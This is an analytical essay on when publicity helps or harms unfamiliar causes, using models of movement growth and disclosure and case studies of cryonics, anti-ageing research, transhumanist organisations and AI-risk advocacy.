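# Publicising transhumanist ideas and AI risk: when attention builds credibility and when it provokes backlash

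## Why publicity can help or harm an unfamiliar cause

People who promote an unfamiliar technology, or warn of an unfamiliar danger, usually start as a small group with an idea that most others would find strange. They have to decide how much public attention to seek, when, and from whom. They can appeal to newspapers and voters, start with the specialists who would have to build the technology or guard against the danger, or keep working and tell nobody yet. Since the 1960s, advocates of human enhancement and, later, people who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly faced this choice, and they have often disagreed among themselves about what to do.

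Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to extend life and improve human abilities well beyond present limits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes it as a loosely defined movement that seeks interdisciplinary ways to enhance the human organism and the human condition. Ageing is a typical target. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Anders Sandberg on the Fermi Paradox, Transhumanism, and so much more*, Sandberg, a transhumanist with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, said that ageing and death should become optional, and that people take for granted a process that kills about 100,000 of them a day. In an interview with the website Nanotechnology Now (2001), Bostrom called for public awareness and informed debate, and for transhumanism to become a legitimate area of academic research, but these goals can conflict.

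AI risk means the danger that advanced AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom told Andy Fitch that the main danger with nuclear weapons is that someone uses them on purpose, whereas with an AI far more capable than people, he worried chiefly that its makers would find it very hard to make it do what they intended. Sandberg recalls that transhumanists were among the few people willing to take such machines seriously, and that if technology could make the future radically better, it could by symmetry make it radically worse. So some of the first people to warn about AI already held other opinions that outsiders found odd, which probably did not help them persuade computer scientists.

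### What attention can bring

An idea that nobody has heard of gets no volunteers and no money. If only one person in ten thousand would care enough to work on it, somebody has to tell a great many people to find those few. Sandberg describes how hard this was in the 1980s, when meeting others with the same unusual views meant travelling or writing letters, and how mailing lists and the web changed it. A group can now pay to reach people. ControlAI, a British non-profit that warns about AI, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A single paid YouTube collaboration drew 1.6 million. View counts are weak evidence of what viewers thought of the videos, however.

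Public attention also gives politicians a reason to act. Experts can tell a minister that a technology needs rules, but the companies that sell it can pay lobbyists to argue the opposite, and it is usually pressure from voters that offsets the lobbying. Companies that care about their public image may accept safety measures they would otherwise refuse. Coverage in serious newspapers also makes a subject legitimate, so a professor or an official can bring it up without seeming eccentric.

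Some advocates would speak out even if it brought none of these benefits. People have a right to hear about a technology that might kill them, and a small group that quietly decides on their behalf is presuming a lot. Silence may also be bad strategy, because other people keep talking. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, argues that researchers who worked privately for years left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals are now filling.

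### Reasons to hold back

Advocates of new technologies have long feared premature moral outrage, meaning condemnation that becomes fixed before the technology exists or anyone understands it. People who first meet an idea through an alarming headline have to judge it by its name and whatever it resembles. Once they have condemned it in public, or a legislature has written that condemnation into law, advocates have to reverse opinions, which is harder than forming them. Publicity causes a backlash when it provokes organised or widespread opposition that leaves the advocates worse placed than before.

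A campaign can also start before its organisers have a policy to propose. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that most people in AI safety then thought only research was useful and that even outreach to elites should wait. The reasoning was that nobody knew how to program an AI to be safe, so there was no measure to propose, and that regulation might restrain scrupulous developers and leave AI development to less scrupulous ones. Eight years later, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht raised a similar problem in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, arguing that the useful policies keep changing with the technology, while a popular movement has to rally around something simple and stick to it.

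Polarisation, the division of opinion on an issue along party or cultural lines, worries people on both sides of the argument. Climate change is the standard example. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a 2023 post written to prepare AI safety advocates for public debate, points out that about half the public grew more sceptical about climate change as the evidence and expert opinion converged. Part of the post's explanation is that people benefit socially from sharing the important beliefs of those around them, and adjust their reasoning to fit. Sandberg thinks environmentalists are now partly stuck on the left, so that a conservative environmentalist has to give up one of the two labels.

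Experts' fear for their reputations can harm an unfamiliar cause more than public hostility does. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) observes that when a topic attracts crackpots, serious academics may avoid it for fear of looking flaky. Those who work on it anyway may suffer for it. Society also loses, because the ablest researchers choose other topics or adopt heavy formalism and expensive apparatus that crackpots find hard to imitate. A publicity campaign that fills the press with wild versions of an idea could make these problems worse even if it didn't turn voters against the idea.

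The idea in *Information Hazards* that applies most directly to dangerous technologies is the attention hazard, which Bostrom defines as a risk that comes merely from drawing attention to some potent idea or data, even when the idea or data are already "known". Someone who wants to do harm must search through a huge number of possible methods, and loud public discussion of the worst one shortens the search. Attention can also create risk through people who mean no harm, since an ambitious investor may see warnings that a technology could be immensely powerful as a reason to build it first. Fear of starting such a race was one reason AI safety researchers kept quiet, and Transformer reports that Bostrom's 2014 book on the danger, *Superintelligence*, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression often backfires, and cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir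 that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Awareness and inclination

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) draws a distinction in *How valuable is movement growth?* that clarifies much of this argument. Writing about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, he places each person on two scales, awareness and inclination. Awareness is how much the person knows about a movement, and inclination is how favourable they are to it, or would be if they learned more. Across a whole group, awareness is the share who have heard of the idea, and inclination is the share who favour it.

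In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 100 have heard of an idea, and 40% of those favour it. After its promoters run a clumsy campaign, 800 have heard of it, and 5% of those favour it.

| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have heard of the idea | 100 | 800 |
| Favour it | 40 | 40 |
| Have heard of it and do not favour it | 60 | 760 |
| Have not heard of it | 900 | 200 |

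The campaign greatly raised awareness but left the number of supporters unchanged, so a promoter tracking either figure would miss the harm it did. Suppose a funding body picks three researchers at random, from among those who know the idea, to judge a grant proposal. The panel would have included at least one sympathiser about four times in five before the campaign, but only about one time in seven afterwards. The promoters have also lost the chance to make a good first impression on most of the 900 people who had not yet heard of the idea. The 760 who know the idea but do not support it are not all hostile, and many may simply be indifferent, but everyone else in the field will now hear about the idea from them.

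Cotton-Barratt separates publicity, which spreads awareness, from advocacy, which reaches fewer people and tries to improve their inclination. His example shows how a stunt can look like a success for years. A movement has 10,000 members, gains ten a day and will eventually reach a million. A controversial act brings in 300 new people, a month's growth, but permanently puts off 1% of those who might ever have joined. That 1% is only 100 people at the movement's present size, so the act seems worthwhile, but it is 10,000 people at full size. Bringing the whole growth curve forward by a month adds roughly 82,000 person-years of work. The missing 10,000 people cancel that gain about eight years after growth levels off, and after twenty years the loss is more than double the gain.

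The effect of publicity depends on where the movement is heading. Cotton-Barratt describes four end states: collapse, saturation (when enough people are already doing the work), lasting controversy, and general acceptance. If a movement will end in saturation or acceptance anyway, publicity gets it there sooner and is often the better use of effort. If it is heading for lasting controversy, the eventual balance of opinion matters more than speed. That balance matters most when the cause needs legislation, since a small favourable group with no opponents may move policy more easily than a large one with loud opponents.

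He says awareness deserves priority when early work is worth much more than late work. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years can therefore accept his whole model and still conclude that there is no time for careful advocacy. Much of the quarrel over publicity seems to stem from disagreement about when dangerous AI will arrive.

The model is a way of thinking and has little data behind it. Cotton-Barratt says he basically pulled his estimates for effective altruism out of his head. He also assumes that people do not forget what they have heard, which makes any argument about lasting damage look stronger. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* includes his model among several and warns that each one hides important issues.

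### How messages lose their detail

Kerry Vaughan, who worked at the same centre, offered an account of how a campaign turns clumsy. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) compares ways of communicating by how much of the original idea survives. This depends on how many ideas the medium has room for, how much nuance it allows, whether the setting encourages people to change their minds, and whether the speaker can see and correct misunderstandings. A long private conversation does well on all four, while a heated political argument on Twitter fails on all of them.

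Vaughan's example is "earning to give", the advice that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. One supporter needed a hundred-page thesis to set out the full argument, which has to account for, among other things, who would otherwise have held the job. The press turned it into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The Centre for Effective Altruism then moved away from the mass media towards books, podcasts and meetings in person. Sandberg also likes podcasts, because they make it harder for a hostile listener to quote one outrageous sentence out of context.

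This seems right about what happens to complicated ideas, but Vaughan does not show that the headlines drove away more supporters than they won, and they reached far more people than any thesis. Some misunderstandings are also more harmful than others. A half-understood appeal to give to good charities does little harm, but a half-understood warning of human extinction or proposal to redesign human beings could do a good deal more.

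### Experts first or the public first

An expert-first strategy means winning over the relevant researchers before seeking wide public attention. Its supporters reason that researchers must do the technical work and that journalists and officials will ask them whether the idea is nonsense. Cotton-Barratt thought a shortage of credible work was limiting attention to threats to human survival, so doing the research was itself one of the best ways to publicise the problem. Bostrom had another reason, telling Fitch that if AI developers felt campaigners were portraying them as villains, they might unite in denying any risk to avoid giving ammunition to fear-mongers. He wanted the people building AI and the people worried about it to become a single community.

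A public-first strategy seeks wide attention so that voters and the press will pressure experts, companies and governments to act. It appeals to people who think the experts will not act on their own because their careers or their employers' profits depend on the technology. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes laypeople as surprisingly easy to persuade that AI could threaten human survival, and machine learning specialists as surprisingly hard to persuade. This is based on one person's conversations, and it can support either starting with the public or focusing on specialists. The post concludes that specialists matter most, since the public sensibly takes its cues from people who know more.

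Leicht argues that a popular movement for AI safety would endanger advantages he thinks the field already has: high credibility among specialists and real, unprompted public support for regulation. If wealthy donors built the movement, opponents could dismiss that support as manufactured, and sober researchers would be associated with protesters' worst moments. He grants that radical groups can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly separate, but doubts that this would happen when both rely on the same funders. He also expects larger grievances, over jobs or the power of technology companies, to displace AI safety as the movement's focus. In November 2025, Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* noted the lack of cohesion between the groups involved, which included striking Hollywood writers, towns protesting against data centres and researchers producing reports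 on the singularity.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First gives the opposite answer in Transformer's 2026 article. He says Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and whichever organised groups turn up will shape the law. The two men disagree less than they appear to, because Leicht, replying to a reader, called democratic engagement clearly important and objected only to building it strategically. He favours narrow organisations that speak for a real constituency, such as artists or young people. Campaigners can also use different messages for politicians and the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that talk of extinction has worked on members of parliament but is the wrong way to get the public to write letters and vote.

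### When any one group can decide for all

The discussion so far has covered a single group deciding whether to publicise an idea. In practice, several groups usually know about the same idea, and any of them can call a journalist. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this alone leads to too much disclosure, even if everyone involved is sensible and means well.

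Suppose that going public would do harm, with a true value of −1, where zero means that it makes no difference. Groups can't observe this value, so each makes its own estimate and goes public if the estimate is above zero. The estimates have independent random errors that follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A group goes public by mistake if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With ten groups, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 0.841^10, or 18%, so the chance that at least one goes public is about 82%. In general, for *N* groups and a true value *V*\* below zero, the probability that at least one goes public is 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*, where *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no greater than *x*.

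This happens even though nobody in the example is selfish or biased towards action. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the most optimistic of ten estimates is usually too high, just as the winner of an auction has often overvalued the prize. One of the paper's historical examples is the *Progressive* magazine's decision to publish the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s. Probably only four governments knew the mechanism then, and all had kept it secret. The magazine's staff pieced it together and printed it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

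Giving every member of a group a veto creates the opposite problem, which matters just as much. If going public has a true value of +1 and any one member can block it, the calculation is the same with the sign reversed. Each member wrongly objects 16% of the time, and in a group of ten at least one objects 82% of the time. Researchers who agree that nobody will speak until everybody is comfortable have given each member such a veto, and will stay silent too often.

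Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The groups can pool what they know, or agree to abide by a vote. Each group can also require a more favourable estimate before it acts, and raise that threshold as the number of groups grows. If five groups abide by a majority vote instead of acting separately, the chance of the mistake in the first example falls from 58% to about 3%. The paper leaves open who should have a vote. If millions of people will live with the consequences, it may seem wrong to poll only the few who can act, which is another argument for the public's right to know.

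The 82% figure may overstate the case for staying silent, because it assumes that groups err independently. Groups that read the same essays and share the same donors will tend to be wrong together, and if their errors were identical, ten groups would be no more dangerous than one. The real figure for a close-knit movement is presumably between 16% and 82%. History also offers evidence against conformity. Bostrom and colleagues admit that mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that loyalty, conformity and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back, and that a general rule of deference would hold them back more.

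Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, seems to offer the best way to reconcile the two. A chemist who finds a promising but doubtful molecule should pass it on, because years of drug trials will catch the mistake. The curse is dangerous where no such safeguard exists, and Armstrong points to small chances of enormous harm, badly regulated fields, and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three categories. A press campaign also lacks a later stage, like a drug trial, at which someone could catch a mistake and withdraw the headline.

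### What to ask of each case

None of these models can settle whether a given campaign helped. Cotton-Barratt remarks that we never get to see how the counterfactuals play out, and advocates on every side are free to credit publicity with whatever followed it. Four questions make the history easier to judge:

- **What did someone publicise, and who was it?** A scientist who reports a result and a campaigner who predicts a catastrophe may reach the same front page and leave very different impressions.
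- **Who reacted?** Voters, legislators, religious leaders, investors and rival researchers can all respond to the same news, and in opposite directions.
- **Did the relevant experts act?** Signing a letter costs little. Changing a research programme, refusing a job or founding a laboratory costs more, and is better evidence that something moved.
- **What would have happened otherwise?** The technology might have won acceptance, or the law might have passed, without any campaign at all.

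## Cryonics and anti-ageing research: attention without scientific backing

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them and restore their health. Technicians pump protective chemicals through the blood vessels, cool the body slowly, and store it (or just the head) in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. Nobody knows how to revive a person, or any other whole mammal, after this treatment. In *The case for cryonics* (2015), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen calls it a speculative practice at the outer edge of science, but defends it because he thinks the chance of success is small but not negligible.

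Cryonics supporters have sought publicity since the 1960s and have kept rough counts of how many people joined, so the results of their publicity are easier to judge than those of most campaigns.

### How cryonics went to the public

Robert Ettinger, the Michigan physics teacher who started the cryonics movement, had the idea in 1931 but waited for someone with better credentials to announce it. In 1948 he published it as a science fiction story, knowing that scientists read the genre, but nobody responded. In 1960 he posted a one-page summary to 200 people he had picked from *Who's Who in America*, with very little result. He then wrote a book, *The Prospect of Immortality*, which Doubleday published in 1964. The writer Charles Platt gave this account in *Cryonics* (1998), the magazine of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, an American cryonics organisation.

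The book put Ettinger on television, where he appeared with guests like Zsa Zsa Gabor and hosts asked whether he would be frozen with his clothes on. It also attracted businessmen. In 1965 one of them told two New York cryonicists that his company would freeze its first customer on international television with the Pope in attendance, and then thousands of people a year, but it never froze anyone. In January 1967 the Cryonics Society of California froze James Bedford, who had died of cancer. *Life* magazine covered it, and Ettinger announced that the world would never be the same. Platt's informants guessed that cryonics organisations had no more than 200 American members at the end of that year.

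The California society's president, Robert Nelson, kept bodies in an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, but the money for liquid nitrogen ran out. The sociologist Grant Shoffstall (2016) recounts in *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* that nine abandoned bodies were found there in 1979, thawed and decomposed. *Cryonics* (1981) reported a court award of $928,594 against Nelson and a mortician. The Cryonics Society of New York had already collapsed in 1974. Publicity had attracted customers before anyone had built an organisation that could look after their bodies for decades.

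### The cryobiologists' reaction

Cryobiologists, who study how living cells and tissues survive cold, were the scientists whose field was closest to cryonics, and they were not hostile at first. In the late 1960s Arthur Rowe, who later edited the journal *Cryobiology*, advised the activist Saul Kent by telephone on how to freeze a body. Rowe afterwards became famous for saying that believing in revival was like believing you could turn hamburger back into a cow. Another cryobiologist, Armand Karow, took a grant from the New York society and wrote a column for its newsletter.

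Mike Darwin (1991), in *Cold War*, describes how this goodwill ended. By about 1970, colleagues had pressed every cryobiologist on the cryonics societies' scientific advisory board to resign. Darwin was a leading cryonicist and calls himself one of the generals in the war, so his account needs some caution, but he quotes many letters and minutes. Kent's explanation is that cryobiologists had hoped people who wanted to survive freezing would pay for research into it, but cryonicists instead spent their time telling the world that the crude methods of the day might already be good enough.

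The Society for Cryobiology formally broke with cryonics after a slide show at its 1981 meeting in St. Louis. A session chairman had invited Darwin to explain cryonics to about 15 people, who seemed fascinated. Rumours then spread that he had shown corpses' heads being cut off. According to a cryobiologist who was friendly to Darwin, the society's officers asked what would have happened if a reporter had been in the room. *Cryonics* (1982) reported that the board argued about cryonics for several hours in March 1982. The members then approved new bylaws by an overwhelming majority in a postal vote, and the bylaws took effect on 15 September 1982.

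Section 2.04 of the Society for Cryobiology's bylaws let the governors, by a two-thirds vote, refuse, suspend or expel anyone whose conduct they considered detrimental to the society. Such conduct included engaging in or promoting practices that misrepresented the science, including "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation".

The best evidence about motives is a letter that Peter Mazur, one of the society's directors, wrote to its lawyer around 1986, which Darwin reprints. Mazur feared that an association with "body-freezers" would damage a legitimate field and its members' careers, and said that some younger members were talking of leaving. He gave three reasons: the approach had no scientific validity, it attracted media attention that had repercussions for the field, and its practitioners charged their clients. He also divided body-freezers into categories, and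 was not much worried by those who kept their views private and otherwise behaved as ordinary cryobiologists.

That last detail suggests that the society minded public association with cryonics more than the belief itself. But publicity was probably not the only cause. Harold Meryman, a president of the society, had written in 1978 that he found the goal of freezing humans deeply disturbing, and he would presumably have felt the same without any press coverage. Platt thinks the real offence was selling a procedure before anyone had shown that it worked, which reverses the normal order in medicine. There was also some jealousy. David Pegg, who worked on preserving organs for transplant, complained that the press ignored his research in favour of the "macabre lunacy" of the cadaver freezers.

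The quarrel harmed people caught between the two sides. In 1985 the society's board refused, by ten votes with one abstention, to publish two abstracts by cryonicists, even though they were about cooling dogs and replacing their blood, not cryonics. Darwin also reports that a supervisor threatened to fire a well-known organ researcher for signing up to be frozen. This case fits Bostrom's point about experts' fear for their reputations.

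In January 2018 the society announced a revision that dropped the reference to freezing the dead but kept the general power to expel people who misrepresent the science, according to *Cryonics* (2018). The explicit rule had lasted 35 years. A position statement later that year treated cryonics as a personal choice and "an act of speculation or hope, not science".

### The Dora Kent investigation

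In December 1987 Alcor staff in Riverside, California, removed and preserved the head of Dora Kent, Saul Kent's 83-year-old mother. Two months later the county coroner's office ruled her death a homicide caused by a lethal dose of barbiturates. Alcor replied that she had died before the procedure began, and that resuscitation after death had circulated the drugs through her body.

On 12 and 13 January 1988 officials searched Alcor's building and took away computers, medicines and a truckload of equipment, some of which the University of California, Los Angeles, believed to be stolen. *Cryonics* (1988) printed Alcor's receipts and its version of events. The university returned over 100 items in April and kept 19 for which it did not accept the proof of purchase. Alcor's liquid nitrogen supplier had meanwhile cancelled its account, a serious threat to a cryonics company, but Alcor found a new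 supplier that charged 35% less. The coroner passed the case to the police that spring, but prosecutors never charged anyone over the death.

Despite what looks like a backlash, Alcor grew faster in these years than at any other time, by nearly 30% a year until the early 1990s. *Cryonics* noted a short article in *TIME* and longer ones in big newspapers on both coasts. One member later wrote that he had joined because of the bad press. He had seen a photograph of the staff in handcuffs and concluded that they must be really committed. One letter can't explain the growth rate, but it shows that bad press can attract a few readers even when it repels most of them.

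### Too much publicity, or too little research?

In "The Failure of Cryonics", an essay in *Cryonics* (1998), Kent wrote that the idea had received "more publicity with less results than any idea in history", after thousands of broadcasts and press stories. Between 700 and 800 people worldwide had arranged to be frozen, and under 100 had been. If the guess of 200 members for 1967 is about right, and the two counts are roughly comparable, membership had grown by some 4% a year for three decades. Smaller efforts also achieved little. *Cryonics* (1983) reported that after one exhibition in 1983, 17 people visited Alcor's premises, eight subscriptions were sold and two people began signing up.

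The numbers have risen since, but not by much for an idea that nearly everyone has heard of. About 250 people had been preserved by 2015, according to Moen's paper. Alcor alone had preserved more than 220 by late 2023, and press reports in the mid-2020s commonly put the worldwide total at around 500. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, awareness of cryonics is very high but inclination towards it is tiny.

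Kent argued that nobody thinks cryonics will work, because the product is terrible. He thought cryonicists should have been paying for research instead of trying a series of gifted salesmen. He did not accept that cryobiologists' attacks were a major cause, noting that vitamin pill sales grew even while doctors called the pills worthless.

The next issue of the magazine carried the replies. Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer on Alcor's board, said that cryonics had grown well until Alcor split in the early 1990s. Growing at 28% a year, it would have had almost 1,200 members by the end of 1998, but it had under 500. He wanted both research and recruitment, with members telling their friends.

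Derek Strong, who had signed up nearly a quarter of Alcor's members himself, had something closer to data. Alcor had surveyed 67 students from college courses on death and dying after they toured its building:

| Question | Yes | Maybe | No | Unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Might cryonics work? | 25 | 26 | 11 | 5 |
| Would you sign up if you could afford it? | 7 | 14 | 38 | 8 |

Although 76% thought cryonics might work, 57% would not sign up even if money were no obstacle. Some didn't want to outlive everyone they loved. The sample was small and unusual, the respondents had just taken a guided tour, and "might work" is a low bar. Still, the results are evidence that disbelief isn't the only reason people don't sign up.

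Fight Aging!'s *Why Is Cryonics So Unpopular?* (2008) quotes another blog's reply to Kent, which observed that technical progress in cryonics had not brought rapid growth in membership. Kent could answer that nobody had yet demonstrated a reversible procedure, as he had in mind, and even Strong agreed that wide acceptance would have to wait for that. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) noted in an email discussion that most people also did not believe in the molecular repair machines cryonicists were relying on, so improved freezing would leave half of the problem unsolved.

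It's hard to blame publicity for the public's refusal of cryonics, since an expensive, unproven treatment that starts after death would be difficult to sell under any strategy. The damage is clearer among experts. Partly because of publicity, cryonicists lost the support of cryobiologists and, with it, much of the research that Kent thought the movement needed.

Luke Muehlhauser (2017) reached a similar view in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of work on AI risk. He was looking for lessons for AI safety, then a very young field. He found that cryonics and molecular nanotechnology (Eric Drexler's proposal for building things atom by atom) had both grown unusually slowly. Advocates of both had courted a popular audience before doing much technical work and had been dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut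 them out.

Bioethics started in the same decade as cryonics but took the opposite approach. By the end of the 1970s, foundations had spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on institutes, scholars and libraries. Bioethicists were available when courts and government commissions needed experts on medical ethics.

Muehlhauser says that doubts about whether cryonics and nanotechnology can work may entirely explain their slow growth, and that he is very uncertain whether the other factors mattered. His account of the cryobiologists' behaviour comes mostly from Darwin's article, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

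### De Grey and the campaign against ageing

Aubrey de Grey started from a better position than Ettinger. He was a computer scientist at Cambridge who had taught himself the biology of ageing, published in scientific journals and organised conferences that established researchers attended. He also avoided the word "transhumanism" and presented his work as medicine. His programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), treats ageing as seven kinds of accumulated damage, including lost cells, mutations and waste that builds up inside and between cells. Doctors would periodically repair this damage rather than slow it.

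The repairs would not have to be perfect. A person's remaining life expectancy normally falls by about a year each year. If medical progress added more than a year annually, the remaining time would never run out. De Grey called this "longevity escape velocity". In his 2004 BBC News article *We will be able to live to 1,000*, he suggested that the first person to reach that age might already be 60. The average lifespan would be about 1,000 years if people permanently kept a young adult's risk of death, roughly one in a thousand each year.

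Reporters loved de Grey's SENS programme, but many gerontologists did not. In November 2005 Huber Warner and 27 colleagues published *Science fact and the SENS agenda* in the journal *EMBO Reports*. They pointed out that none of de Grey's proposed therapies had extended the life of any organism. They called the claim that the whole programme could reverse ageing "so far from plausible that it commands no respect at all" among informed scientists. In his published reply, de Grey argued that specialists in ageing were poor judges of a plan that drew on many other fields.

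*Technology Review*, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to settle the matter with a prize. In July 2005 it and de Grey's Methuselah Foundation each put up $10,000 for any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". Five judges, including the geneticist Craig Venter and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, considered three eligible entries and announced in July 2006 that nobody had won. The magazine still gave its $10,000 to Preston Estep and his colleagues for the most eloquent attempt.

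This was a victory for de Grey only in a narrow sense, though his supporters often treat it as a win. The terms put the whole burden of proof on the critics, and a plan can be worth debating even if it is almost certainly wrong. Nathan Myhrvold, another judge, placed SENS in a middle ground of untested ideas that some people may find intriguing and others are free to doubt.

### The quieter language of healthspan

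Some of the same critics meanwhile made a more modest case to politicians. Jay Olshansky, Daniel Perry, Richard Miller and Robert Butler published *In Pursuit of the Longevity Dividend* in 2006, and all of them except Perry had signed the *EMBO Reports* critique. They proposed slowing ageing enough to delay its diseases by about seven years. An adult's risk of death roughly doubles every seven or eight years, so this would cut the risk at any given age by about half. They talked about healthy years and the cost of medical care, and did not claim that anyone would live to 1,000.

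This approach became known as geroscience, the study of how ageing drives chronic disease. Researchers in the field favour the term "healthspan", the number of years a person lives in good health. Its evidence included a 2009 report from a testing programme at the US National Institute on Aging, which found that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice even when treatment began at 600 days of age, late middle age for a mouse.

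A great deal of money followed. Google founded the ageing research company Calico in 2013, and a year later Calico and the drug maker AbbVie agreed to invest up to $750 million each in joint work. Altos Labs launched in 2022 with $3 billion to study how to rejuvenate cells. The XPRIZE Foundation announced a $101 million healthspan prize in 2023. In January 2026 Life Biosciences said that US regulators had cleared the first human trial of partial reprogramming, which tries to reset old cells to a younger state. The trial is for people with diseases of the optic nerve.

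There is little evidence that de Grey influenced most of this. Cynthia Kenyon had doubled the lifespan of a worm by changing a single gene in 1993, and the mouse testing programme began before he was well known. The field had its own evidence, journals and government funding, so it would probably have grown without him. He did bring in some money directly, including a $3.5 million pledge from the investor Peter Thiel in 2006. He may also have interested other technology investors in the subject, though nobody seems to have measured this.

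There is equally little sign that he held the field back. Leicht said radicals can help moderates only if outsiders can clearly tell them apart, and 28 signatures in a journal made that fairly easy. Cryobiologists also tried to separate themselves from cryonics, but their society had only about 300 members and no comparable series of results to offer reporters instead.

Moderate language has not always secured funding, either. The best-known proposed trial in geroscience would give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, to 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 to test whether it delays several diseases of old age at once. Its organisers presented the plan to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2015, and the agency was sympathetic. Ten years later they were still trying to raise the money, because metformin is off patent and no company stands to profit much from the result.

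## Transhumanism: one named movement or many separate technologies

De Grey kept the word "transhumanism" out of his campaign, and the geroscientists saw no need for it. Others thought that longer lives, sharper memories and the transfer of minds into computers belonged together, and that people who wanted them needed a common name. The biologist Julian Huxley had suggested one in 1957. "We need a name for this new belief," he wrote. "Perhaps transhumanism will serve."

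### From a mailing list to an association

Few people took up Huxley's suggestion at first. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), many small groups in the 1970s and 1980s were devoted to cryonics, space colonies or life extension, but they often had little contact with each other and no common outlook. Max More and Tom Morrow began to change this when they launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. ("Extropy" was coined as the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics.) More wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism, which had a clear libertarian slant. Bostrom thinks the institute's email list may have mattered most, because it introduced many people to transhumanist ideas in the mid-1990s. Sandberg and Robin Hanson were among the regulars. The list cost almost nothing to run and mainly reached people who were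 already inclined to agree.

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 because they wanted a "more mature and academically respectable" transhumanism, without the cultishness that critics saw in some earlier gatherings. They started with a short Transhumanist Declaration and a long list of questions and answers, and more than fifty people commented on drafts of the list. The Declaration advocates wide personal choice over enhancement, but four of the eight points in the 2009 version mention risks, and one of those four calls for heavy spending to reduce threats to human survival.

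The association also published a scholarly journal. After the sociologist James Hughes became its secretary in 2001, it adopted a constitution and built up local groups. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers did all of its work. That was several times the number who had signed up for cryonics after three decades of publicity, though joining an association is a much smaller commitment than arranging to be frozen.

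Transhumanist ideas entered universities more easily than the name did. Bostrom, director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Oxford Alumni Magazine (2009) that the university could bring careful reasoning to questions that academics had left to sensationalist journalists, gurus with books to sell and "assorted crackpots". In the interview he discussed human enhancement at length without using the word "transhumanism". Sandberg, who worked at the same institute, said that it was not transhumanist, although many of its questions were close to transhumanist ones. The World Transhumanist Association also dropped the word, and has called itself Humanity+ since 2008.

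### The world's most dangerous idea

In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight prominent intellectuals which idea would pose the greatest threat to human welfare if people embraced it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, a member of President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, chose transhumanism.

Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, thought the movement's central idea was already part of ordinary medicine, because a drug or genetic test that helps the sick can often enhance the healthy too. He held this view while admitting that it was tempting to dismiss the movement as a cult, and he made fun of a press release headed "Cyborg Thinkers to Address Humanity's Future". He expected people to accept one reasonable-looking improvement after another without noticing the moral harm, rather than convert to transhumanism.

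Fukuyama most feared the loss of equality. Democracies give the same rights to people who differ greatly in beauty, strength and intelligence, and he thought this depended on a belief that all humans share an essence that matters more than those differences. The belief was hard won, since the declaration in 1776 that all men are equal left out women and black people. Transhumanists want to modify that essence. If some people made themselves superior, they might claim greater rights. Others might feel forced to follow, but the world's poorest would probably be unable to.

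Fukuyama also argued that human traits depend on each other, so changing one would change others in ways nobody could predict. In his view, people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and people without aggression couldn't defend themselves.

Bostrom (2004), in a reply also called *Transhumanism*, concentrated on equality and found three assumptions in the argument. The first is that there is a unique human essence, which he doubted because the human gene pool is always changing and other primates closely resemble us. The second is that only beings with this essence can have value and equal rights. But most people think the welfare of some animals matters, and they would surely not deny moral standing to a visitor from space who was conscious and could tell right from wrong. The third is that enhancement would destroy the essence. If "essence" means something like the capacity for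 moral agency, a better memory or a longer life would leave it intact. He added that equality before the law has never required people to be equally able.

This seems a good answer to the claim that enhanced and unenhanced people would deserve different rights. It is a weaker answer to a prediction about how they would treat each other, because societies have denied people rights over far smaller differences. Bostrom accepted part of this worry, agreeing that either group could discriminate against the other and that enhancements should be widely affordable. He did not address the argument about interdependent traits in his reply.

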